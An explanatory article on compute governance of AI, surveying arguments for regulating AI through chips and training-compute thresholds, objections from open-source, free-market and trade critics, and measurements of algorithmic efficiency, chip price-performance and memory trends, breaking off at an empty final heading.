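# Objections to computing power as the main lever of AI governance, 2021–2023

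## The case for governing AI through computing power

Compute governance means controlling computing power, or using information about it, to reach policy goals for artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" here means both the computing power that trains or runs AI systems and the chips that supply it. Between 2021 and 2023, a small group of researchers argued that governments could oversee advanced AI by overseeing those chips. Several of them were at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in Oxford. By the end of 2023, the United States had restricted exports of AI chips to China and adopted a compute-based reporting rule for its own companies. Objections came from open-source programmers, free-market analysts, trade specialists and the researchers themselves.

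### Training, inference and FLOP

Most leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a computer works through a large body of text, images or other data, measures how badly the network predicts it, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This process, called a training run, takes weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to turn a user's input into an output. One inference uses a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but popular services perform so many that inference takes up most AI computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites company estimates that put its share between 60 and 90 per cent.

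Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An estimate of a training run's size is the number of chips times the peak number of operations each can perform per second, times the running time, times the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve in practice. An Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, peaks at about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in a number format common in training. Five thousand A100s running for six months at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

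Developers buy compute because it has reliably given them better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a network's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and network size grow. These laws predict particular skills much less reliably, which matters for any rule that treats compute as a stand-in for danger. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Price-performance, the computation per second that a dollar of hardware buys, doubled only every two to two and a half years, which accounts for a factor of less than a hundred over the same period. Much of the rest came from companies spending more and wiring more chips together.

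### The chips and their makers

An AI chip is a data-centre processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. It developed from the graphics processing unit (GPU) used in gaming computers, which performs many similar calculations at once. AI chips also have high interconnect bandwidth, meaning they pass data to one another quickly, so thousands can work on one model as a single cluster. Gaming GPUs lack this bandwidth, and much of the dispute over enforcement is about how much this matters.

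A few companies dominate the supply of computing power for AI. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia, a US company with no factories of its own, designs most of these chips and had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Most AI developers rent their chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this rental ("cloud") market outside China.

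The clusters are also physically large. One that Amazon announced in 2023, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in the world that year.

### Why the proponents chose compute

Tim Hwang, a research affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, made an early version of the argument in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He observed that hardware production is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation. He warned that this advantage "may not be permanent", because methods that learn from fewer examples might reduce the need for compute, and researchers who depended on hard-to-get chips would have a reason to develop such methods.

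Lennart Heim, a computer engineer, took up the idea in October 2021 in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays he labelled exploratory (Heim 2021). He named three features that set compute apart from talent, ideas and data. Compute takes up physical space, with supercomputer centres the size of football fields, so outsiders can track it more easily than software. It needs enormous amounts of energy and cooling water. Its supply chain is highly concentrated, which gives governments a few places to watch or intervene.

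Heim also argued that people in AI governance seemed closer to agreement on what to do with compute, which was to restrict access for "less cautious actors", than on other matters. This is weak support for the policy, because it reports the views of a small community and leaves open who would judge caution. In a footnote, Heim thought it fairly likely that governments would tighten export restrictions on AI hardware, and might class it legally as a weapon, "within the next decades"; the first major tightening came a year later.

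By 2024 the list had settled into four properties, which Sastry and colleagues set against the other ingredients of AI:

- Detectability: a large training run needs thousands of chips, a big building and a great deal of power. Finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing, however, and most data centres also run work unrelated to AI.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Once data or an algorithm is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.
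- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure their speed. Comparing the talent of two research teams, or the quality of two algorithms, is far harder.
- Supply-chain concentration: one or a few companies control each of several essential steps.

The four features are not equally likely to last. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview published that June, Heim called excludability and quantifiability fundamental features of compute, but described concentration as a "state of affairs" that could change, though he did not expect it to soon.

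Proponents also had to explain why a government should control the training of models, when most regulation deals with how people use a product. Sastry and colleagues argued that running one copy of a trained model takes comparatively little compute, so anyone who stole the weights or downloaded published ones could run it undetected. They added that some harms may not depend on how much a model is used. A design for a pathogen, for example, can spread without the model that produced it. This reasoning justifies controlling the training only of models with such abilities, and using it to support compute governance requires that compute can distinguish them from other models.

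### Three claims

In the same interview, Heim distinguished two claims that people often conflate: that compute is governable, and that "by governing compute, I can govern AI systems". The case for a policy also depends on a third claim, that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, writing that just because compute is a useful tool does not mean governments should use it in all cases.

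Governing AI through computing power requires authorities to find the relevant chips, identify who uses them and cut off those who break the rules. There are several reasons to doubt that they can. Volunteers might pool ordinary computers over the internet and train a model outside any data centre. Buyers might smuggle chips, or already own enough of them. Security features built into chips might not withstand a determined state, and China might build a supply chain beyond other governments' control.

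Governing compute is a way to govern the most capable AI only as long as those systems need a great deal of it. Heim said that if a new algorithm let everyone train GPT-4 on a smartphone, he would have a hard time governing such systems. Algorithms that need less compute for the same performance push in that direction. So do small specialised models, the copying of a large model's abilities into a smaller one, and techniques that improve a finished model by using more computation when it runs. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives a counterexample to its own case. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for models like GPT-4.

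Proponents mainly replied that efficiency gains also help the richest developers. As long as more compute keeps producing more capable models, each year's most capable model will come from a few large clusters, even as the previous year's abilities become cheap to reproduce. This reply supports policies aimed at the newest models, but it gives little support to policies aimed at a fixed danger, such as help with making a weapon, because the compute needed to reach that danger keeps falling. Cheaper chips cause the same problem and also make detection harder, since more people can afford a given amount of compute.

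Some objections concern harms that compute governance could cause even if it worked as intended. Monitoring could expose private or commercial data. Licences could shield established companies from competitors, and export bans could reduce allied firms' sales and push China towards self-sufficiency. An authoritarian government could use the same controls to strengthen its hold on power.

### From essays to rules

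The main events fall within six years:

- March 2018: Hwang published his paper on hardware and the social impact of AI.
- October 2021: Heim set out the three features of compute.
- 7 October 2022: the US government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- March 2023: Yonadav Shavit, at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to check AI chips for evidence of forbidden training runs. His paper is Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*
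- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured licences for powerful AI systems.
- July 2023: Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed safety standards for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, and ways to enforce them. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.
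- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Export controls were in force a year before the United States had any compute-based rule for its own developers, and that rule required them to file reports but not to get permission to train. Heim remarked in June 2023 that compute governance was already happening, "but it's happening to China". The difference in timing shaped the objections. Critics of the export controls could point to a published regulation and companies' responses, while critics of domestic licensing were responding to drafts that could still be changed to meet a complaint, by moving a threshold or adding an exemption.

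Altman's testimony made the domestic idea prominent. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham asks whether tools like OpenAI's should be licensed, and Altman answers, "We've been calling for this." The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that he wanted a US or global agency that could withdraw the licence. As Heim understood him, one possible trigger for licensing was a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Altman was less enthusiastic when he next testified, in May 2025, and stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

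### The doubters

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the best-known objection from open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to use and modify. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to *Frontier AI Regulation* within days. He called limits on training compute "impossible to enforce" because people around the world can pool their computers. His larger complaint was about power. He argued that if only a few companies hold the full models while everyone else gets a restricted service, every ambitious organisation will try to steal the weights or spend the roughly $100 million needed to train its own. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful applications, not the development of models. He and the proponents disagree about whether anyone could detect harmful use in time once a dangerous model exists.

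Academic critics focused on the link between compute and capability. Sastry and colleagues cite Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, on the possibility that an unforeseen improvement requiring little compute could drastically change what a system can do, while leaving it below a compute threshold intended to cover systems that capable.

Free-market analysts such as Adam Thierer objected that licences would restrict competition and invite regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Howard's essay was popular in these circles. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), reprinted his abstract with a request that readers not forget "these basic truths".

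Critics of corporate power feared much the same result, but their argument started from who owned the compute. A handful of companies already held most AI compute, nearly all start-ups building advanced models depended on a large cloud company for access to it, and people from the leading laboratories were helping to write the proposals. Several of the 2024 paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. GovAI's summary of the paper acknowledged that readers might suspect bias towards developers' interests and called the suspicion "healthy".

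Specialists in trade and in China focused their objections on the export controls. Some pointed to the losses to American and allied firms. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, was among those who thought Washington had acted too early and should have kept China reliant on chips from democracies. Others questioned how the controls were targeted and enforced. Gregory Allen, who studies technology policy in Washington, answered the common charge that the controls would push China to make its own chips. He replied that China had been working towards independence in chips long before the controls of October 2022.

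Proponents raised many of the most precise doubts themselves. Shavit pointed out that sellers had already shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme required and some perhaps impossible to locate. Because of these chips and ordinary consumer hardware, his system could not reliably detect training runs below a certain size. It also could not stop anyone from copying a model's weights after an illegal run had produced them. Heim called compute "somewhat of a blunt tool". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed him on how long the approach could last if training that needed a supercomputer in 2023 might need only a home computer within a decade or two, and Heim answered that it would buy time.

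### What each kind of evidence can support

These doubts rest on very different kinds of evidence. A regulator can use the measured trend in algorithmic efficiency to work out how quickly a compute threshold will become outdated, but the trend does not settle whether the next frontier model will need more compute or less. Training a model across scattered machines proves that this can be done at the size tried, but not that it would work or be economical at a thousand times that size. Experiments with small or copied models show what those models can do on the tasks tested. An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions, and a reader who rejects the assumptions need not accept its conclusions. Designs for chip monitoring identify the technical problems that would have to be solved. Arms control precedents establish that states have accepted intrusive inspections before, but whether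 they would accept them for data centres is a political matter. Market studies can describe who held power before a licensing rule existed, but not how much the rule would add to that power. Forecasts about the export controls are the easiest to check, because the controls took effect and years of results followed, though nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have grown without them.

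## Measurements of algorithmic efficiency

A compute threshold is a fixed number, but the compute needed to reach a given capability falls as researchers find better training methods. A rule that once covered every model with some dangerous ability will miss more and more of them as developers reach that ability with training runs too small to report. How soon this happens depends on how fast the required compute falls, which is known as the growth of algorithmic efficiency. When the debate over compute governance began, researchers had measured that growth mainly in image recognition.

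### The image-recognition studies

Machine learning researchers usually report progress as a higher score, which can come from better methods, more compute, or both. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, instead fixed the score and tracked the compute needed to reach it. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time.

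Two OpenAI researchers trained open-source versions of AlexNet and its successors and noted when each one reached AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the compute each network needed by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes and used half as many operations in each. Over the seven years studied, the compute required for AlexNet's accuracy halved about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the traditional pace of Moore's law would have contributed a factor of 11 over the same period.

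The factor of 44 is fairly uncertain. AlexNet had come within half a per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have made the factor 30. Changing how quickly the networks adjusted their weights during training often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. But a comparison over a shorter period, using the higher accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50 as the target, gave almost the same halving time, 17 months.

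Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, arrived at a faster rate by a different route. They retrained nothing. Starting from a dataset of 124 vision models, they estimated each model's training compute from its published design and fitted a statistical model that explains accuracy by compute, data and year. Its central quantity is "effective compute", measured on a logarithmic scale:

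C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

A year of better methods adds α_year to C, and a doubling of actual compute adds α_compute × log 2. Better methods therefore take log 2 × α_compute / α_year years to match one doubling of compute. The model's best estimates of the two coefficients, 0.154 for compute and 0.159 for the year, give about eight months. Refitting the model to resampled data gave an average of nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 25 months.

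The choice of target explains part of the gap between nine months and 16. Later methods appear to save little compute if early networks could reach the target with a little extra, but an enormous amount if early networks could hardly reach it however much compute they used. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated halving times ranging from 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy (counting only the single best guess) to less than one month at 88 per cent. A regulator therefore cannot apply one halving time to every capability. Compute requirements may fall fastest for abilities that have only just become possible, which are the ones a frontier rule is meant to cover.

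A third result concerned language models and needed no new kind of network. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as the company's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights and learned from more than four times as much text, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests. Developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Hernandez and Brown had seen something similar on a small scale when shrinking ResNet-50 to suit the easier AlexNet target halved the compute required. Anyone who read about Chinchilla could copy the method at once, so the smooth halving times above are averages over sudden gains.

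### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a rule applies to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, and some capability takes exactly that much compute to train when the rule takes effect. If the compute needed for that capability halves every T months, it will be 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/T) FLOP after t months.

| Halving time | Needed at the start | After three years | After five years |
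|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: 16 months | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Fast: 9 months | 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

After five years, the training run is a thirteenth of its original size at the slow rate and about a hundredth at the fast rate. At the fast rate, a developer who initially needed some 50,000 A100 chips for six months would need only 500 for the same period. Across the confidence interval that Erdil and Besiroglu reported, the five-year reduction could be as small as fivefold or greater than a hundred thousandfold. Their result established that a fixed threshold decays, but was too imprecise to show legislators whether it would stay useful for two years or ten.

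### Lowering the threshold

Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold as methods improve. In Shavit's monitoring scheme, this would mean accounting for smaller quantities of chips. Halving the threshold every nine months would keep pace with the fast rate in the table.

Each cut to the threshold, however, brings more people under the rule. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Heim drew confidence from how few developers a rule would have to cover. He thought that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time, and he wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000. A threshold lowered to 500 chips to keep covering the same capability would reach well beyond both groups, including people whose models have nothing to do with the danger in question. Inspectors would have to check more sites for every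 forbidden run they might find. Falling chip prices would further increase the number of people covered.

Regulators also could not reliably enforce a threshold below the smallest training run that Shavit's system could detect. He ruled out policing people's personal computers to find smaller runs, calling it "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Lowering the threshold therefore works only until the compute needed for the capability falls to that minimum. If the minimum were 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, a rule that began at 10²⁶ would last about five years at the fast rate of efficiency improvement and nine at the slow one.

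*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that the amount of monitored compute must either grow over time or be large from the beginning. Starting large avoids a political fight over each extension, but legislators would have to put many developers under supervision while they are still harmless.

Shavit's design partly addressed the problem by also letting inspectors check how a model performed on agreed tests. Algorithmic progress weakens a limit on FLOP but not a limit on performance. But inspectors would have to know about a training run before they could test the resulting model, so they would still need to monitor ever smaller runs.

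### Growth at the frontier, language and secrecy

Heim's main reply was that the compute behind leading models, which doubled every six months, was growing faster than the compute needed for a given capability was falling. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 1,000, and efficiency, at the fast rate, by a factor of 100. The newest models would therefore stay above a fixed threshold by a growing margin, though the compute needed for a five-year-old capability that is still dangerous could fall below it.

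Another reply was that findings about images might not carry over to language models, the systems that most worried policymakers by 2023. Hernandez and Brown had themselves called it an open question how far their trend would generalise. Yet the little evidence they had on language pointed to faster gains. On a standard translation test, the Transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, meaning that the compute required had halved every six months. A second comparison on the same test showed a ninefold reduction in one year. Both comparisons end with the Transformer, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but they gave no reason to expect slower gains in language.

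The third reply concerned secrecy. Wiblin and Harris noted in their introduction to the interview that the top laboratories had stopped publishing their latest algorithms, which might prolong the usefulness of compute governance, though not for very long. Secrecy helps keep capabilities expensive for outsiders, but it also deprives regulators of the figures they need to decide when to lower a threshold. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that methods companies have discovered but not yet used can leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers.

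The data available in 2023 could not settle these arguments. Hernandez and Brown had studied only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and seen clear progress, and they thought the gains might be small on some reasoning tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too little data to show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. Both studies measured accuracy in labelling photographs, which is very different from skill at writing malware or designing a pathogen. Measuring the compute needed to match an existing model's performance also leaves out the progress that first made that performance possible. Hernandez and Brown guessed that simply enlarging an earlier game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute.

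### Estimates for language models

Later estimates removed most of the doubt about language. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three of them. The research group Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, equivalent to halving the compute needed every six months. Gundlach and colleagues, also in 2025, estimated growth of about threefold a year, equivalent to a halving every seven and a half months.

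The three figures measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Amodei's is an insider's guess, while Gundlach and colleagues derived theirs from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Still, all three rates are slightly faster than the best estimate for vision and at least twice as fast as the 2020 figure, so the hope that progress would be slower in language has not held up. At threefold a year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁴ by October 2026, and would need about 4 × 10²³ in 2028.

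### Whether the gains depend on scale

That calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Research in 2025 and 2026 gave reasons to doubt this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how the saving could grow with scale. A "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its weights for each input, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

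If real methods behave like this, the usual way of measuring progress overstates how quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of more than three times. If the company instead tested the 2026 methods at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, it might find that the 2025 methods needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to do as well, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson is writing about whether AI research could accelerate itself, and he thinks the bias is small for companies that measure progress every few months. The bias matters more for a threshold, because developers who stay below it use new methods in smaller training runs than those of the frontier developers who first reached the capability.

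Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency gains directly in small training runs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better text improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so together they improved efficiency about 44-fold in six years, which is equivalent to halving the compute needed every 13 months. Threefold growth each year would have improved efficiency more than 700-fold over the same period.

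Some of that shortfall may reflect the easy tests and the use of public methods only. But Patel and Han also give a reason to expect it. Much of the research on models went into making very large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and that work is of little use to someone with a small budget. Better text may instead help small models more than large ones, since small models have no spare capacity to waste on poor material. The 13-month figure cannot simply replace the others, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 100,000 times larger than anything in the experiment. It does suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls more slowly for the smallest developers than the headline rates imply. However, the largest gain came from public collections of text, which secrecy at the leading laboratories does not hold back.

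### The acceleration of 2026

Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 might mean all these rates are out of date. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that come next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, plotted log-perplexity for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

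A curve of how well models predict text, plotted against their release dates, does not measure algorithmic efficiency, because it does not separate the effects of more compute, more or better data, and better methods. Calculating a halving time from it would require knowing the compute behind each model. A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that the curve steepened because OpenAI, after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity all at once. If so, the steep stretch is a period of catching up and should flatten out. It covers less than a year, which is too short to tell.

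The measurement has weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI changed the way it divides text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison, and that the set of unseen test material is small. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, mainly through later stages of training and the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December, likewise notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

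Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the progress that pretraining scores miss. At a fixed pretraining score, reasoning models with published weights still improved over time on a broad index of capabilities, at about 52 per cent of the pace of the best such models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). Halving times based on pretraining alone therefore understate how quickly a given amount of training compute becomes more dangerous.

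Pachocki released the data to propose that developers agree on limits defined partly by this score. Unlike a limit in FLOP, such a limit would not weaken as methods became more efficient, but Larsen and colleagues doubt that it would be hard to evade. They point out that a very capable model trained never to produce the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score.

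## Measurements of chip prices and of how widely AI chips spread

Cheaper chips have the same effect on a compute threshold as better training methods. Each year a fixed budget buys more operations, and ordinary machines eventually match the data-centre hardware of earlier years. Critics of compute governance argued that controls on data-centre chip sales would stop working once ordinary hardware could train a dangerous model. They also argued that controls on new chips would come too late if enough chips were already in circulation.

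### How fast computing gets cheaper

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI measured price-performance across 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each card's peak speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

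The 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used improved somewhat faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but the interval for that figure (1.54 to 3.13) includes the general rate. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that laboratories had simply bought better GPUs as their budgets grew. The best value available each month doubled only every 2.95 years. All these rates are far slower than "Huang's law", a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years.

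Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Heim and a third colleague, found similar rates, with computing per dollar doubling every 2.1 years for AI hardware and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. At the slower rate, the price of a given amount of computing falls to about a quarter in five years. The image-recognition studies implied that better methods would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 13 to 100 over the same period. Falling chip prices therefore put less pressure on a fixed threshold than better methods did.

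Both studies measured speed on 32-bit numbers, although AI developers were moving to shorter formats that use less memory and less of the chip's area. AI chips with special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic ran on average about eight times as fast in that format as in 32-bit, a gain equal to about seven years of progress at the usual rate. Developers cannot keep shortening numbers forever, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calls continued gains of this kind implausible. It finds that Huang's law, which mixes formats of different lengths, gives a rate of progress nearly double the real one.

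More recent figures from Epoch AI show prices falling faster. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the performance an average dollar bought grew by 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Unlike the earlier measures, this one weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it and values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies paid to have them made. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market.

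Although computing has become cheaper, leading chips have become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. Small buyers can rent a share of such a chip, but few could buy one. Older models have not become much cheaper either. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin reported a colleague's prediction that demand for AI would push chip prices up. The price of an H100 instead fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, a much smaller change than the overall improvement in performance per dollar.

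### Why memory matters

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. If memory delivers them too slowly, the arithmetic circuits sit idle, a problem engineers call the memory wall. According to *Where will machine learning go after transformers on GPU?* (2024), a history of the hardware, shrinking transistors sped up switching more than data movement. Computing power doubled roughly every two years and memory speed roughly every seven, so by about 1995 ordinary processors were often waiting for data.

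AI hardware has followed the same pattern, though the gap is narrower:

| Quantity | Chips | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per dollar | All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 4.1-fold |
| Speed per dollar | GPUs common in AI research, 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 5.3-fold |
| Speed | AI hardware, 2010–2023 | 2.3 years | 4.5-fold |
| Memory capacity | AI hardware, 2010–2023 | 4 years | 2.4-fold |
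| Memory bandwidth | AI hardware, 2010–2023 | 4.1 years | 2.3-fold |

The 2026 study of Nvidia's data-centre chips found an even wider gap. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.44 years, while memory size and bandwidth took at least 3.3 years to double.

Slow growth in memory makes the connections between chips more important. The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide them among many chips, which must exchange results throughout the training run. Google used 6,144 chips to train its language model PaLM. According to figures that Shavit collected, an H100 can exchange data with neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes per second, while Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can do so at only 64.

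Operations per dollar overstates how useful ordinary hardware is for training. In the 2023 study by Epoch AI, an AMD gaming card offered more 32-bit operations per dollar than any other chip, yet such cards are much less suitable for large training runs. However, Shavit cited early research suggesting that people could train large models on consumer cards if they accepted substantially higher costs and slower training. He also noted that licence terms often keep gaming cards out of data centres, though someone willing to break the terms could still use them there.

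### Could ordinary processors replace AI chips?

Some researchers questioned whether training needed GPUs. *SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019) presented a method for training certain neural networks on a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in laptops and servers. The team came from Rice University and Intel, which makes CPUs.

A neural network's weights belong to units called neurons, arranged in layers. GPUs are fast because they calculate all the neurons in a layer together, as one large matrix multiplication. For any particular input, however, most neurons contribute little or nothing. SLIDE looks for the few that matter and skips the others:

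1. It computes a short code from each neuron's weights, using a "hash function" that tends to give similar lists of numbers the same code, and files the neuron under that code.
2. When an input arrives, it computes the input's code and retrieves the neurons filed under it, which are the ones likely to respond strongly.
3. It calculates only those neurons, treats the rest as zero, and adjusts only the weights between active neurons.
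4. It refiles neurons whose weights have changed.

The savings multiply from layer to layer, so if one neuron in 100 is active in each layer, only about one weight in 10,000 needs adjusting. The work also becomes mostly looking up scattered items in memory, where a GPU has much less of an advantage.

On a large product-recommendation task, SLIDE trained a network in one hour on a 44-core CPU, while Google's TensorFlow took 3.5 hours to reach the same accuracy on an Nvidia V100. TensorFlow on the same CPU was more than ten times slower than SLIDE, so the gain came from the method. Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, then made SLIDE two to seven times faster by using features of newer Intel processors. They also argued that CPUs could have an advantage in memory, because a single CPU machine could hold three terabytes, enough in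 theory to train a model the size of GPT-3, while a specialised chip of the time had 32 to 64 gigabytes.

Kirchner (2022), in *Compute governance*, considered how policy would change if ordinary processors (CPUs) could replace AI chips. Proposals to control AI chips assumed that advanced AI needed them, because they were up to a thousand times more efficient than CPUs. If CPUs sufficed, governments would have to monitor a much larger market, with a much larger second-hand trade, in which Intel mattered more than Nvidia. Existing CPU supercomputers could also be used for AI. Kirchner calculated that Japan's Fugaku could repeat the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, in under a week, on the strong assumption that the software would run on it without trouble.

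Kirchner nevertheless concluded that CPUs "probably won't" make a comeback. SLIDE works only if few neurons respond to each input, which is not true of all networks, and its hash function has to suit the type of data. Nobody had shown that SLIDE would scale to a supercomputer. Three years after publication, few people used it, whereas the Transformer had spread through almost every area of AI in about the same time. The CPU machine in the test was also no cheaper than the GPU machine. But Kirchner may have understated SLIDE's speed on the tasks that suited it. Kirchner treated the later sevenfold gain as SLIDE's whole advantage over GPUs, and estimated that it could bring advanced AI at least six years closer. Daghaghi and colleagues had measured that gain against the original SLIDE on the same CPU, so it came on top of SLIDE's existing lead over the V100.

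Later spending supports Kirchner's conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $355 billion on AI chips from 2023 to 2025, and they would have had good reason to use CPUs if CPUs had done the work for less. Activating only part of a network did become common, but in mixture-of-experts models that run on AI chips. Heim estimated that someone using ordinary chips would still need about 100 times as many. Wiblin pointed out that designers can gain this much from specialisation only once. AI chips may therefore keep their lead without extending it much further.

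### The chips already sold

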